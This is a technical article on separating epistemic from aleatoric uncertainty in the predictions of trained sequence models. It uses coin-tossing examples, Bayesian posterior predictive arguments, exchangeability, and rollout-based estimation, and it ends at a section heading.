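# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Predictions of a Trained Sequence Model

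## The two kinds of uncertainty and how the training data arise

A sequence model is a program that takes the items of a sequence so far and gives a probability for each item that might come next. The items are fragments of text in large language models, and in other models they may be measurements, moves and rewards in a game, or rows of a table. A model may give an item a probability of one half because the item is random and nobody could predict it better, or because it depends on a fixed fact that can't yet be determined from the sequence. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. Coin tosses are the simplest example of how a trained model's predictions mix the two.

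A fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads on the next toss. So does an unexamined trick coin drawn at random from a box with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. A thousand tosses of the fair coin leave that probability unchanged, but a single toss of the trick coin shows how every later toss will land. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a similar example with unequal odds, in which one coin lands heads two times in three, and the other has a two-in-three chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The forecasts for a single toss are again the same.

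Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next toss that would remain even if we knew θ. All of the uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, and none of the uncertainty about the trick coin is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing some fixed quantity, here θ, and more data can reduce it. Most real cases involve both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard survey, repeats the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence because there is little data.

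### A mint and its coins

We can picture the source of the training sequences as a mint that makes coins with many different biases. A setting on its machine, η, determines how often each bias occurs. Each training sequence records the results of tossing a new coin a number of times.

In general terms, η is the hyper-parameter, and it fixes the prior, the distribution from which the latent parameters θ come. Each sequence draws its own θ from the prior, and the items y₁, …, yₙ then follow from θ:

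θ ~ p(θ | η), then yₜ ~ p(y | θ) for t = 1, …, n.

A training set of a million sequences therefore contains a million draws of θ and only one of η.

*In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) uses a somewhat more general version of this process, in which each item may also depend on an input and on the items before it. Each sequence in that paper records play in a different game. θ can also be something other than a number, such as a patient's state of mind in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024), where the sequence is a series of questions and answers with that patient.

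The model sees the tosses and never the coin. It has adjustable weights, ψ, and at each step it turns the context c, meaning the items so far, into a distribution for the next item:

pψ(y | c), with c = (y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Training adjusts the weights to lower the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that actually came:

loss = −log pψ(yₜ | c).

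Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if the model gave what happened a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and infinite if it gave zero. Minimizing the total log loss over the training set is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights under which the observed sequences are most probable.

Against this model one can set an ideal reasoner who knows the prior and applies Bayes' rule. After seeing the context, the reasoner holds a posterior, a distribution over θ that weights each value by how common it is at the mint and how well it accounts for the tosses:

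p(θ | c, η) ∝ p(θ | η) p(c | θ).

To predict the next item, the reasoner averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | c, η) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | c, η) dθ.

For the trick coin, one head puts all the posterior probability on θ = 1 and raises the predicted probability of heads from one half to 1. If the mint instead produces coins with biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is one half before any toss, two thirds after one toss that lands heads, and close to the observed frequency after many tosses. In the ideal limit, the sequence model learns this predictive distribution from training without being given θ or the prior.

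### Dividing the uncertainty

Two formulas each divide the uncertainty of a prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes both for neural networks. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a language model that learns a task from examples in its context. In each formula below, the averages run over the posterior given the context.

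One measures uncertainty by variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the right side splits it into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average spread of the outcome once θ is fixed, and the epistemic part is the spread of the forecasts that different values of θ would give. For an outcome coded as 0 or 1, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the aleatoric part as E[θ(1 − θ)] and the epistemic part as Var(θ).

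The other formula uses entropy, H, which is the log loss that a forecaster expects by their own lights:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

Here the aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if θ were known. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the next item and θ. Jayasekera and colleagues interpret it both as the amount one should expect to learn about θ from seeing the next item and as the average disagreement between the forecast from each value of θ and the forecast that blends them.

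For the mint where all biases are equally common, the predicted probability of heads before any toss is one half, so the total entropy is 1 bit. A coin with known bias θ has entropy −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ). Averaged over θ from 0 to 1, each of the two terms is 1/(4 ln 2), so the aleatoric part is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits. The remaining 0.279 bits are epistemic.

| Coin | Variance: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Entropy in bits: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
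|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trick (two heads or two tails) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All biases equally common, no tosses seen | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| The same, after five heads and five tails | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 |

All four rows have the same total variance and the same total entropy, since all four predictions are one half. The two formulas agree on the extreme cases and differ in between. With no tosses seen, a third of the variance is epistemic, but only 28% of the entropy is. There is no need to choose between them, because they correspond to different losses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) treats uncertainty as the loss one expects from the best available action, so squared error leads to variance and log loss to entropy. *Subjective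 Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends this approach, deriving a family of published measures by applying one decomposition to different losses. Sequence models train on log loss, so entropy is the natural choice for them, though variance is often more convenient when the outcome is a number.

### What the critics object to

The mathematics of the formulas is uncontroversial, but researchers have argued at some length about whether the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit them.

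Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the numbers in the table. A uniform distribution over θ usually represents complete ignorance, so they would expect a measure of epistemic uncertainty to reach its maximum there. Mutual information is only 0.28 for that distribution, and it reaches its maximum of 1 for the trick coin, where the learner has already narrowed θ down to two values. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same two-valued case to show how much definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal in this case if it means disagreement, and close to minimal if it means the number of models still in play. If it means distance from the training data, the example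 doesn't give enough information to determine it.

Much of this conflict goes away once we specify what the uncertainty is about. Mutual information with the next toss measures how much ignorance of θ matters for predicting that toss, not ignorance of θ as such. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias has a great deal to learn, but one toss reveals only a little of it. A single toss therefore gives less information about a uniformly distributed θ than about the trick coin. Over a long run of tosses the order reverses, because the information about a uniformly distributed θ grows without limit, while for the trick coin it stays at one bit.

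Wimmer and colleagues also make a more fundamental objection. The aleatoric term is an average over current beliefs, so it only estimates the coin's randomness and changes as those beliefs change. In the last two rows of the table, ten tosses raise the "irreducible" part from 0.721 to 0.942 bits, even though the coin itself is unchanged.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the literature uses "aleatoric" for four quantities: the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after unlimited data, the entropy of the process behind the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, and the average entropy given the parameter. It uses "epistemic" for three more: the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the parameter's distribution, and mutual information. Quantities that share a name can differ widely. Suppose the coin has a bias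 of 0.9, so that its own entropy is 0.469 bits. A long run of tosses will lower the entropy of the prediction from 1 bit to about 0.469 bits. That fall of 0.531 bits is nearly twice the mutual information at the start, which is 0.279 bits.

At the mint, though, 0.279 is exactly the average reduction over all the coins it makes, because the coins come from the distribution that the formula averages over. The formula is still wrong for most single coins. Wimmer and colleagues accept such averaging for a learner who knows how often each case occurs, and object to it mainly when a uniform distribution is used to represent ignorance. The guarantee holds only for coins from the same mint. Alamri and colleagues' decomposition has a further term, which they call bias, for the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth, and nobody can compute it from the model alone. A model given coins from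 a different mint can therefore be badly wrong without either of the usual two terms reflecting the error.

Another criticism concerns which uncertainty counts as irreducible. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that the roll of a fair die has no aleatoric uncertainty once someone has measured all the relevant physical quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the choice of model matters too. When a straight line is fitted to curved data, some error remains no matter how much data there is, and researchers disagree about whether to call that error aleatoric, since a more flexible model would remove it. With a chatbot, the boundary even shifts during a conversation. If a question is ambiguous, nothing in the text can resolve the uncertainty about what the user meant, but the chatbot can ask.

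Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more training data do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example, a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit that determines the answer to one question and has no effect on the answer to another. All the training data concern the second question. However many are collected, the mutual information between the bit and the answer to the first question stays at one bit. The uncertainty about that answer is therefore wholly epistemic by the usual measure, but not epistemic by the usual definition, which requires that more data reduce it. A single answer to the first question would remove it completely. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on how the data are gathered. The problem also arises in practice when the relevant data are rare rather than absent. If they make up a small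 fraction *p* of the data collected, the uncertainty does eventually shrink, but a sample reduces it very little until its size is comparable to 1/*p*.

The terms remain usable even if all of these critics are right. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep them, provided that writers say exactly what they mean by them. This is easy for sequences generated as they are at the mint, because the unknowns are separate objects. "Aleatoric" refers to uncertainty about the next item given θ. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty about θ unless another unknown is named beside it. Young's condition is just as easy to meet. More tosses of the same coin reduce uncertainty about its θ. More training sequences come from other coins, so they can reduce uncertainty about η but, once the prior is known, not about this coin's θ.

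Outside such a setting, choosing θ takes some judgment, because no one drew a latent parameter for a page of prose. De Finetti's theorem partly helps. If the order of the items in an infinite sequence does not affect its probability, then there is some θ such that the items are independent given θ. Jayasekera and colleagues and Ye and Namkoong both build on that result. The words in ordinary text do not meet this condition, though a list of examples in a prompt may come close. Coin-tossing experiments avoid the difficulty because the experimenter drew every θ and can compute both parts of the uncertainty exactly. Dai and colleagues use the same framework to argue that the predictions of a well-trained sequence model include epistemic uncertainty about θ but not about η.

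## Why maximum likelihood teaches a model to average over the latent parameter

Maximum likelihood teaches a sequence model to average over a coin's bias θ because training fits the weights ψ, not θ. The same weights must make predictions for every coin in the training set, including the many that land heads twice and then tails, so after two heads the model still gives tails some probability. If we instead fitted θ itself to those two tosses, maximum likelihood would pick θ = 1, the value under which two heads are most probable, and predict heads on every later toss.

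### Counting at the mint

Suppose the mint that makes every bias between 0 and 1 equally often supplies 1,200 training sequences. A coin with bias θ lands heads twice in a row with probability θ², which averages 1/3 over all the coins, so about 400 of the sequences begin with two heads. The average of θ³ is 1/4, so about 300 begin with three.

A model could predict tosses just by counting, without using θ or its prior. To predict the toss after two heads, it would find the 400 sequences that began with two heads, count the 300 that continued with another head, and output 3/4. The ideal reasoner of the previous section would also predict 3/4, because Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), gives 3/4 when h and n are both 2.

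The two answers agree because the 400 sequences come disproportionately from coins that favour heads. A coin with a bias of 0.9 begins with two heads 81 times in 100, and a coin with a bias of 0.1 does so once in 100. The mint made equal numbers of both, so among the sequences that begin with two heads, 0.9 coins are 81 times as common as 0.1 coins. Selecting those sequences reweights the coins by their likelihood, as Bayes' rule does, and seven eighths of the coins that produced them have a bias above one half. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) say that Bayes' rule has implicitly filtered such data, so to anyone who has seen only the context, the next item looks as if it came from the posterior predictive distribution.

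The same program would learn different predictions from a different mint's coins. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact prediction for a common family of priors, the beta distributions. After h heads in n flips, the probability of another head is (α + h)/(α + β + n), where α and β set the shape of the prior. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform mint again. With both at 10, most coins are nearly fair, about 26.2% of sequences begin with two heads and 14.3% with three, so after two heads the counting model outputs 0.55 instead of 0.75. The model doesn't need to be given the prior separately, because the frequencies in the training set already reflect it.

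### From counting to log loss

Real models can't work from a lookup table, since there are 2ⁿ possible contexts of n tosses. They lower the log loss instead. Dai and colleagues show in three steps that this leads to the same place. (The formulas below leave out η, which has one value throughout.)

Begin with all the sequences that share a context c. Within that group the next item follows some distribution p(y | c), whatever produced it. The model's average loss on the group is

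−Σ p(y | c) log pψ(y | c) = H(p(· | c)) + D(p(· | c) ‖ pψ(· | c)),

where the sum runs over the possible next items y. H is the entropy of the true conditional distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [p(y | c) / pψ(y | c)] over the items that actually occur. The equation follows from adding and subtracting log p(y | c) inside the sum.

Next, average over contexts and add up the positions in the sequence:

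expected loss = C + Σₜ E[D(p(· | c) ‖ pψ(· | c))].

The constant C contains the entropy terms and does not depend on the weights. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's output equals p(y | c) in every context that can occur.

The last step is to work out what p(y | c) is. By the definition of conditional probability, it is the probability of the context followed by y, divided by the probability of the context. Each sequence had its own θ, so both probabilities are averages over the prior:

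p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(c | θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ p(c | θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | c) dθ.

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution. The model with the lowest expected loss outputs exactly this, although θ never entered the loss.

After the coin lands heads twice, a model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the next flip has an average loss of 0.811 bits. A model that gives it 2/3 has an average loss of 0.835 bits, and the difference of 0.024 bits is the divergence. A model that commits to the best-fitting bias, θ = 1, has an infinite loss, because a quarter of these sequences continue with a tail.

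In the more general process that Dai and colleagues use, p(y | θ) becomes p(y | x, c, θ), where x is the input, and the argument still holds. Their formula for the posterior uses only the outputs as evidence about θ, which is correct when the inputs carry no information about θ. If someone who knew θ had chosen the inputs, those choices would also be evidence, and minimizing log loss would teach the model to use them.

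Ortega and colleagues had stated this result five years before that paper, observing that a loss computed from the sequences alone forces the model to average over whatever generated them. The statistical half is older still. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, prove that the posterior predictive distribution gives a statistician who knows the prior the lowest average loss. Ortega and colleagues later added that a network can reach the same predictions by fitting samples, without anyone computing a posterior, which is intractable for most interesting priors.

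The theorem describes the network's outputs and doesn't establish how the weights produce them or whether anything inside the network resembles a posterior. At most, it implies that the network must retain the information about the context needed for the right prediction, which for coins is the number of heads and the number of tails.

### What not knowing θ costs

A predictor that knew θ would give the next item the probability p(y | θ), while the best predictor without that knowledge gives it p(y | c). The average gap between their losses is the mutual information between the next item and θ, given the context:

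E[−log p(yₜ | c)] − E[−log p(yₜ | θ)] = I(yₜ; θ | c).

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, propose this gap as the definition of epistemic uncertainty for any loss, not only log loss. For log loss, the gap is the epistemic part of the entropy formula in the previous section, averaged over contexts. One could therefore calculate epistemic uncertainty from a loss curve if one also knew the loss of a predictor with access to θ.

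By the chain rule for mutual information, the gaps over a sequence sum to I(y₁, …, yₙ; θ), the information that the whole sequence carries about θ. Each bit the predictor learns about θ from the sequence therefore adds to its loss only once. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, write the average loss per item as the sum of an irreducible part and an estimation part, and the estimation part is this total divided by n.

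For the uniform mint we can compute everything exactly.

| Tosses already seen | Extra loss on the next toss (bits) | Total extra loss so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 4.38 |

For the trick coin, the total reaches one bit with the first toss and then stops growing. When θ can take only finitely many values, the total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. When θ is continuous, the total keeps growing, but slowly.

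Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that if θ consists of d continuous parameters and the distribution of the data changes smoothly with them, the total is (d/2) log n plus a constant, with an error that vanishes as n grows. Haussler and Opper credit Ibragimov and Hasminskii with an earlier version. The factor of one half can be seen in the case of a coin with unknown bias. After n tosses, the posterior for the bias has a width of roughly 1/√n, so the tosses have narrowed it to one of about √n distinguishable values, and specifying which one takes log √n = ½ log n.

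The constant depends on the prior and on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with θ. The formula in Xu and Raginsky, averaged over the coins of the uniform mint, gives ½ log₂ n − 0.60 bits. At 100 tosses this is 2.72 bits, and the exact value is 2.74. For a single coin, the constant includes the negative logarithm of the prior density at its bias, as *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* sets out. Halving that density adds one bit to the total, so a model needs more evidence to adapt to a kind of coin that was rare in training.

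Xu and Raginsky also derive the rate for a single step, about d/(2n) in natural-log units, or 0.72·d/n bits. They prove that the gap never grows on average as the context gets longer, though it can grow in a particular context. Suppose 99% of a mint's coins are fair and 1% have two heads. Before any toss, the epistemic part is only 0.01 bits, because the coin is almost certainly fair. After seven heads in a row, the chance that the coin has two heads is 56%, and the epistemic part is 0.32 bits.

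Jeon and colleagues' decomposition holds for sequences in which each item depends on those before it, as words do, as well as for independent data such as coin flips. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) extends Clarke and Barron's analysis to such dependent sequences under mild technical assumptions.

The extra loss is a small part of the total loss. Over 1,000 tosses, the randomness of the coins adds an average of 721 bits, and ignorance of their biases adds 4.4. Nearly all the pressure on a model to handle epistemic uncertainty correctly therefore comes from the early part of each sequence.

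### When the argument holds

Dai and colleagues state the conditions as "sufficient data and model capacity". Fortini and colleagues add that training must reach the global minimum of the loss. The derivation also assumes that each sequence has its own θ and that the contexts given to the model will resemble those in training.

The training set needs enough sequences because the derivation minimizes an average over all the sequences the mint could produce, whereas training minimizes an average over the ones in the set. Among 400 sequences that begin with two heads, the fraction whose third toss is also heads will typically differ from 3/4 by about 0.02. The problem is much worse for longer contexts. There are over a million possible runs of twenty tosses, so most of those in a training set of 1,200 would occur only once. A model then gets the lowest training loss by memorizing the set and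 giving probability 1 to whatever came next, which is useless on a new coin. Experimenters who generate their own data can avoid this by drawing fresh sequences at every training step, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) do in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, so that the network never sees the same one twice. When the number of sequences is limited, even an ideal learner has some further loss because it does not yet know what the sequences have in common. Jeon and colleagues call this loss meta-learning error and show that it shrinks as the number of sequences grows.

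If a model lacks the capacity to represent the right prediction, training leads it to the best prediction it can represent. Suppose a model can use only the last toss. At the uniform mint, it minimizes its loss by predicting heads with probability 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, however long the sequence is. After a hundred heads, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 101/102, but the model still outputs 2/3. It averages correctly over the coins given the last toss, but it keeps epistemic uncertainty that the full context would have removed. Coins are an easy case because the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the counts of heads and tails are enough. Ortega and colleagues point out that without such regularity, the number of cases a model has to distinguish grows exponentially with sequence length.

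Training may not find the right answer even when the network could represent it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum. The derivation does at least measure the failure, as the average divergence that remains. But a small divergence is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 0.696 and the plain frequency of heads is 0.700. Using one in place of the other increases the average loss by only about 0.00005 bits, so training barely favors the Bayesian answer there. Experiments are needed to show how close networks come, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found close agreement on a number of small tasks.

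If every sequence came from the same coin, there would be nothing to average over. With a bias of 0.7, 49% of sequences would begin with two heads and 34.3% with three, so a third head would follow the first two 70% of the time, the same rate as after any other context. The model would store this bias in its weights as a fixed fact. Its predictions would contain no epistemic uncertainty about θ, and it would keep predicting 0.7 for a new coin regardless of the tosses it saw. The same reasoning applies to η. In an intermediate case, a million sequences might all come from two coins, with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. The ideal model would then average over only those two values, and its prediction would never exceed 0.7, however long the run of heads.

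The remaining condition is that the contexts a model is given after training also occur in training. The loss weights each divergence by how often its context occurs in training, so it doesn't constrain the model's predictions in contexts that never occur. If the mint's sequences stop at ten tosses, two models can share the lowest possible loss and disagree completely about the eleventh. A network's predictions in such contexts depend on how it happens to generalize, and Ortega and colleagues single out sequences longer than those in training as a risk.

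A model can also predict poorly from a familiar context if the context comes from a new source. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin twice will get two heads a quarter of the time. The model trained on the uniform mint's coins will then predict a third head with probability 3/4, which is the correct posterior predictive probability for the mint's coins, but this coin's probability of heads is still 1/2.

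## Why one prediction cannot separate the two kinds, and several can

The fair coin, the trick coin and a new coin from the uniform mint all get the same forecast of 50% heads, because the forecast depends on the posterior only through the average of θ:

P(Y = 1 | c) = E[θ | c].

Any two posteriors with the same average lead to the same forecast, even if their spreads differ. Better training doesn't make it possible to tell them apart from that forecast, because the ideal reasoner also forecasts the average.

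The same problem arises with numerical data. Suppose the posterior for an object's weight θ, given the readings so far, is normal with mean a and variance σ², and each new reading adds independent normal noise with variance τ². *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a one-step prediction does not separate the two variances. The prediction for the next reading is normal with mean a and variance σ² + τ², so a total variance of 1 could be 0.9 from ignorance of the weight and 0.1 from noisy scales, or the reverse. Someone who knows τ² from a source other than the prediction can subtract it to find σ².

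### Predicting two items together

A sequence model can also give the probability of two heads in a row. Tosses are independent given θ, so this probability is the average of θ². Subtracting the square of the average of θ leaves the covariance of the two tosses:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ).

The right-hand side is the epistemic part of the variance formula. For the fair coin, it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. For the trick coin, two heads in a row have probability 1/2, so the epistemic part is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. For the uniform mint, it is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

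Two queries to the model are enough to compute it. Read off the forecast p for heads, append a head to the context, and read off the new forecast p′. Then Var(θ) = p(p′ − p). After five heads and five tails at the uniform mint, p is 1/2 and p′ is 7/13, which gives 1/52, or 0.019. Nobody has to toss the coin, since the extra head is hypothetical. The calculation measures how far one more head would move the forecast. In the weighing example, a reading one unit above the expected value raises the next prediction by σ²/(σ² + τ²). That is 0.9 if most of the variance is ignorance and 0.1 if most of it is noise. (One of the methods for tabular data in a later section relies on the size of such updates.)

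The probabilities of pairs of tosses don't fully determine how entropy splits into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Suppose a mint makes only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers, with biases of 0.789 and 0.211. The variance of θ is 1/12, as at the uniform mint, so the two mints give the same probabilities for every pair of tosses. But the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.256 bits at the two-coin mint and 0.279 bits at the uniform mint. Longer runs distinguish the two mints. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ, and these averages for all k together determine the whole distribution of θ. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that samples of the next item alone cannot identify the distribution of a coin's bias, but long sampled sequences can.

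### Exchangeability and the martingale property

So far the argument has assumed that the tosses are independent given θ. A trained model supplies predictions and no θ, so we need a condition that refers to predictions alone. That condition is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y_π(1), …, y_π(n)) for every length n and every reordering π.

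At the uniform mint, Laplace's rule gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. It gives heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. Each toss changes the forecast for the next, so the tosses are not independent, but their order doesn't affect the probability of the sequence.

By de Finetti's theorem, mentioned earlier, every infinite exchangeable sequence has the form

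P(y₁, y₂, …) = ∫ ∏ₜ p(yₜ | θ) μ(dθ)

for exactly one distribution μ. Exchangeable predictions therefore imply a latent parameter and a prior, even if nobody specified either. Ye and Namkoong draw on a further part of the result, which de Finetti shares with Hewitt and Savage: θ is a function of the infinite sequence. For a coin, it is the long-run frequency of heads. Uncertainty about θ is then the same thing as uncertainty about items that have not arrived yet.

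The sequence has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and we draw both, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. But the covariance between the draws is −1/4, which cannot be the variance of θ because a variance is never negative.

Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which means that the model's prediction stays the same on average when the model adds its own samples to the context. After two heads at the uniform mint, the forecast is 3/4. If the model samples another head, which has probability 3/4, the forecast rises to 4/5. If it samples a tail, the forecast falls to 3/5. The average is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4. The average should stay the same because the model's own samples contain no new evidence about the coin.

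Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. Averaged over many attempts, the model's prediction for a patient should be the same whether it fills in that patient first or last. If it differs, the model has changed its prediction based on data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

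If sampling continues forever, forecasts that stay between 0 and 1 and don't drift on average will converge to a limit with probability one, by Doob's convergence theorem. The limit varies from one continuation to the next, and its average over all of them is the current forecast. For an exchangeable sequence of coin tosses, the limit is θ.

### The rollout method

These results justify a procedure for extracting the posterior from a model that only predicts the next item. For a coin, it works as follows.

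1. Start from the context c.
2. Sample the next toss from the model's prediction and append it to the context.
3. Repeat step 2 until the model has generated J tosses. This is one rollout.
4. Record the fraction of heads among the generated tosses.
5. Go back to c and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are I rollouts.
6. Compute the variance of the I recorded fractions. This estimates the epistemic variance, and a histogram of the fractions approximates the posterior.

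Each fraction is approximately a draw from the posterior because of de Finetti's formula. Applied to the continuation of c, it gives

P(yₜ, yₜ₊₁, … | c) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | θ) p(θ | c) dθ.

We would get the same distribution by drawing one θ from the posterior and then forever tossing a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The long-run fraction of heads would then equal θ, by the law of large numbers. The model never draws a θ, but its rollouts have the same distribution, so their long-run fractions of heads follow the posterior over θ.

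This works because of the feedback in step 2. Starting from an empty context at the uniform mint, the model samples the first toss with a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the model samples the next with a 2/3 chance of heads, so early results push different rollouts towards different frequencies. After J tosses, every number of heads from 0 to J is equally likely, so the fractions of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the biases of the mint's coins. If we sampled every toss from the original 50% forecast instead, every fraction would end up near one half.

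When J is finite, a rollout's average still contains some randomness from the individual tosses. Its variance is σ² + τ²/J in the weighing example and Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/J for coins.

| Coin, no tosses seen | J = 1 | J = 10 | J = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Uniform mint | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Trick | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rollout of length one is the one-step prediction, so we can't use the first column to tell the coins apart. Falck and colleagues also describe recording the model's final forecast in each rollout instead of the fraction of heads. The variance of this forecast across rollouts approaches the limit from below. For the uniform mint, it is 0.069 after 10 tosses and 0.082 after 100.

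The method takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Mittal and colleagues generate 20 rollouts of 20 items for each candidate, or 400 predictions, while the formula for pairs needs two. With only 20 rollouts, the estimated variance is typically off by about a third. But rollouts approximate the whole posterior and also work for data that are not binary.

### What is lost by treating future items as independent

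Mittal and colleagues also measure the cost of relying on one-step predictions. Suppose a forecaster has to assign a probability to the next m items together. One option is to multiply the model's successive predictions, updating the context after each item. The other is to use the current one-step prediction for every item, as if the items were independent. If the model's predictions are exactly right, the second option increases the expected log loss by

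Σᵢ I(yᵢ; y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ | c), summed over i = 1, …, m,

where y₁, …, yₘ are now the future items. Each term is the information that the earlier future items carry about the next one.

Over ten tosses, the loss for the trick coin is 9 bits, because treating the tosses as independent gives ten heads a probability of 1/1,024 when the true probability is 1/2. The loss is 1.55 bits for a coin from the uniform mint and zero for the fair coin. At the uniform mint, the loss per toss rises from 0.155 bits over ten tosses to 0.251 over a hundred and 0.274 over a thousand, approaching 0.279 bits, the epistemic part of the entropy. Joint predictions over long sequences therefore recover the entropy split as well as the variance split.

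In the Gaussian example of Mittal and colleagues, the loss is

½ [m log(1 + σ²/τ²) − log(1 + mσ²/τ²)],

where σ² is the variance of θ given the context. Take the two weighing cases again, both with a total variance of 1. Over ten readings, independence costs 13.4 bits if ignorance makes up 0.9 of the variance and 0.22 bits if it makes up 0.1. A later section describes how much worse the one-step approach did in the same paper's experiments on exploration and on choosing which data to label.

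### Why ignoring the order of the context is not enough

Several networks for exchangeable data are designed to make the same prediction however the context is shuffled. Mittal and colleagues give a small counterexample showing that this does not guarantee exchangeability. A model generates items that are 0 or 1. The first two are independent, and each is 0 with probability 1/3. The third is 0 with probability (y₁ + y₂)/2. Swapping the first two items never changes the prediction for the third, so the model's predictions do not depend on the order of its context.

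If the first item is 1, the model gives the second item a probability of 1/3 of being 0. Averaged over the possible second items, the probability that the third is 0 is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The martingale property fails because adding only the model's own sample moves the prediction from 1/3 to 5/6 on average. Exchangeability fails too, because the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 4/9 while 1, 0, 1 has probability 1/9. Shuffling the context tests only the order of items already seen, but exchangeability also requires that swapping a seen item with a future one leave the sequence's probability unchanged.

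Requiring the network to ignore the order of items may not be worthwhile. Mittal and colleagues found that, on synthetic curves, a standard network that processes items in order did about as well as an order-ignoring one at the sequence lengths used in training, and about 10% better at longer ones. The standard network's rollouts also took less computation.

An ideally trained model satisfies both conditions without any special design, because all its predictions come from one exchangeable distribution. A real network satisfies them approximately, and its errors can build up over a long rollout. A model can also pass the martingale test and still be wrong. For example, a model that always predicts 50% passes, but its rollouts show no epistemic uncertainty even for a trick coin.

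### Training sets with one label per input

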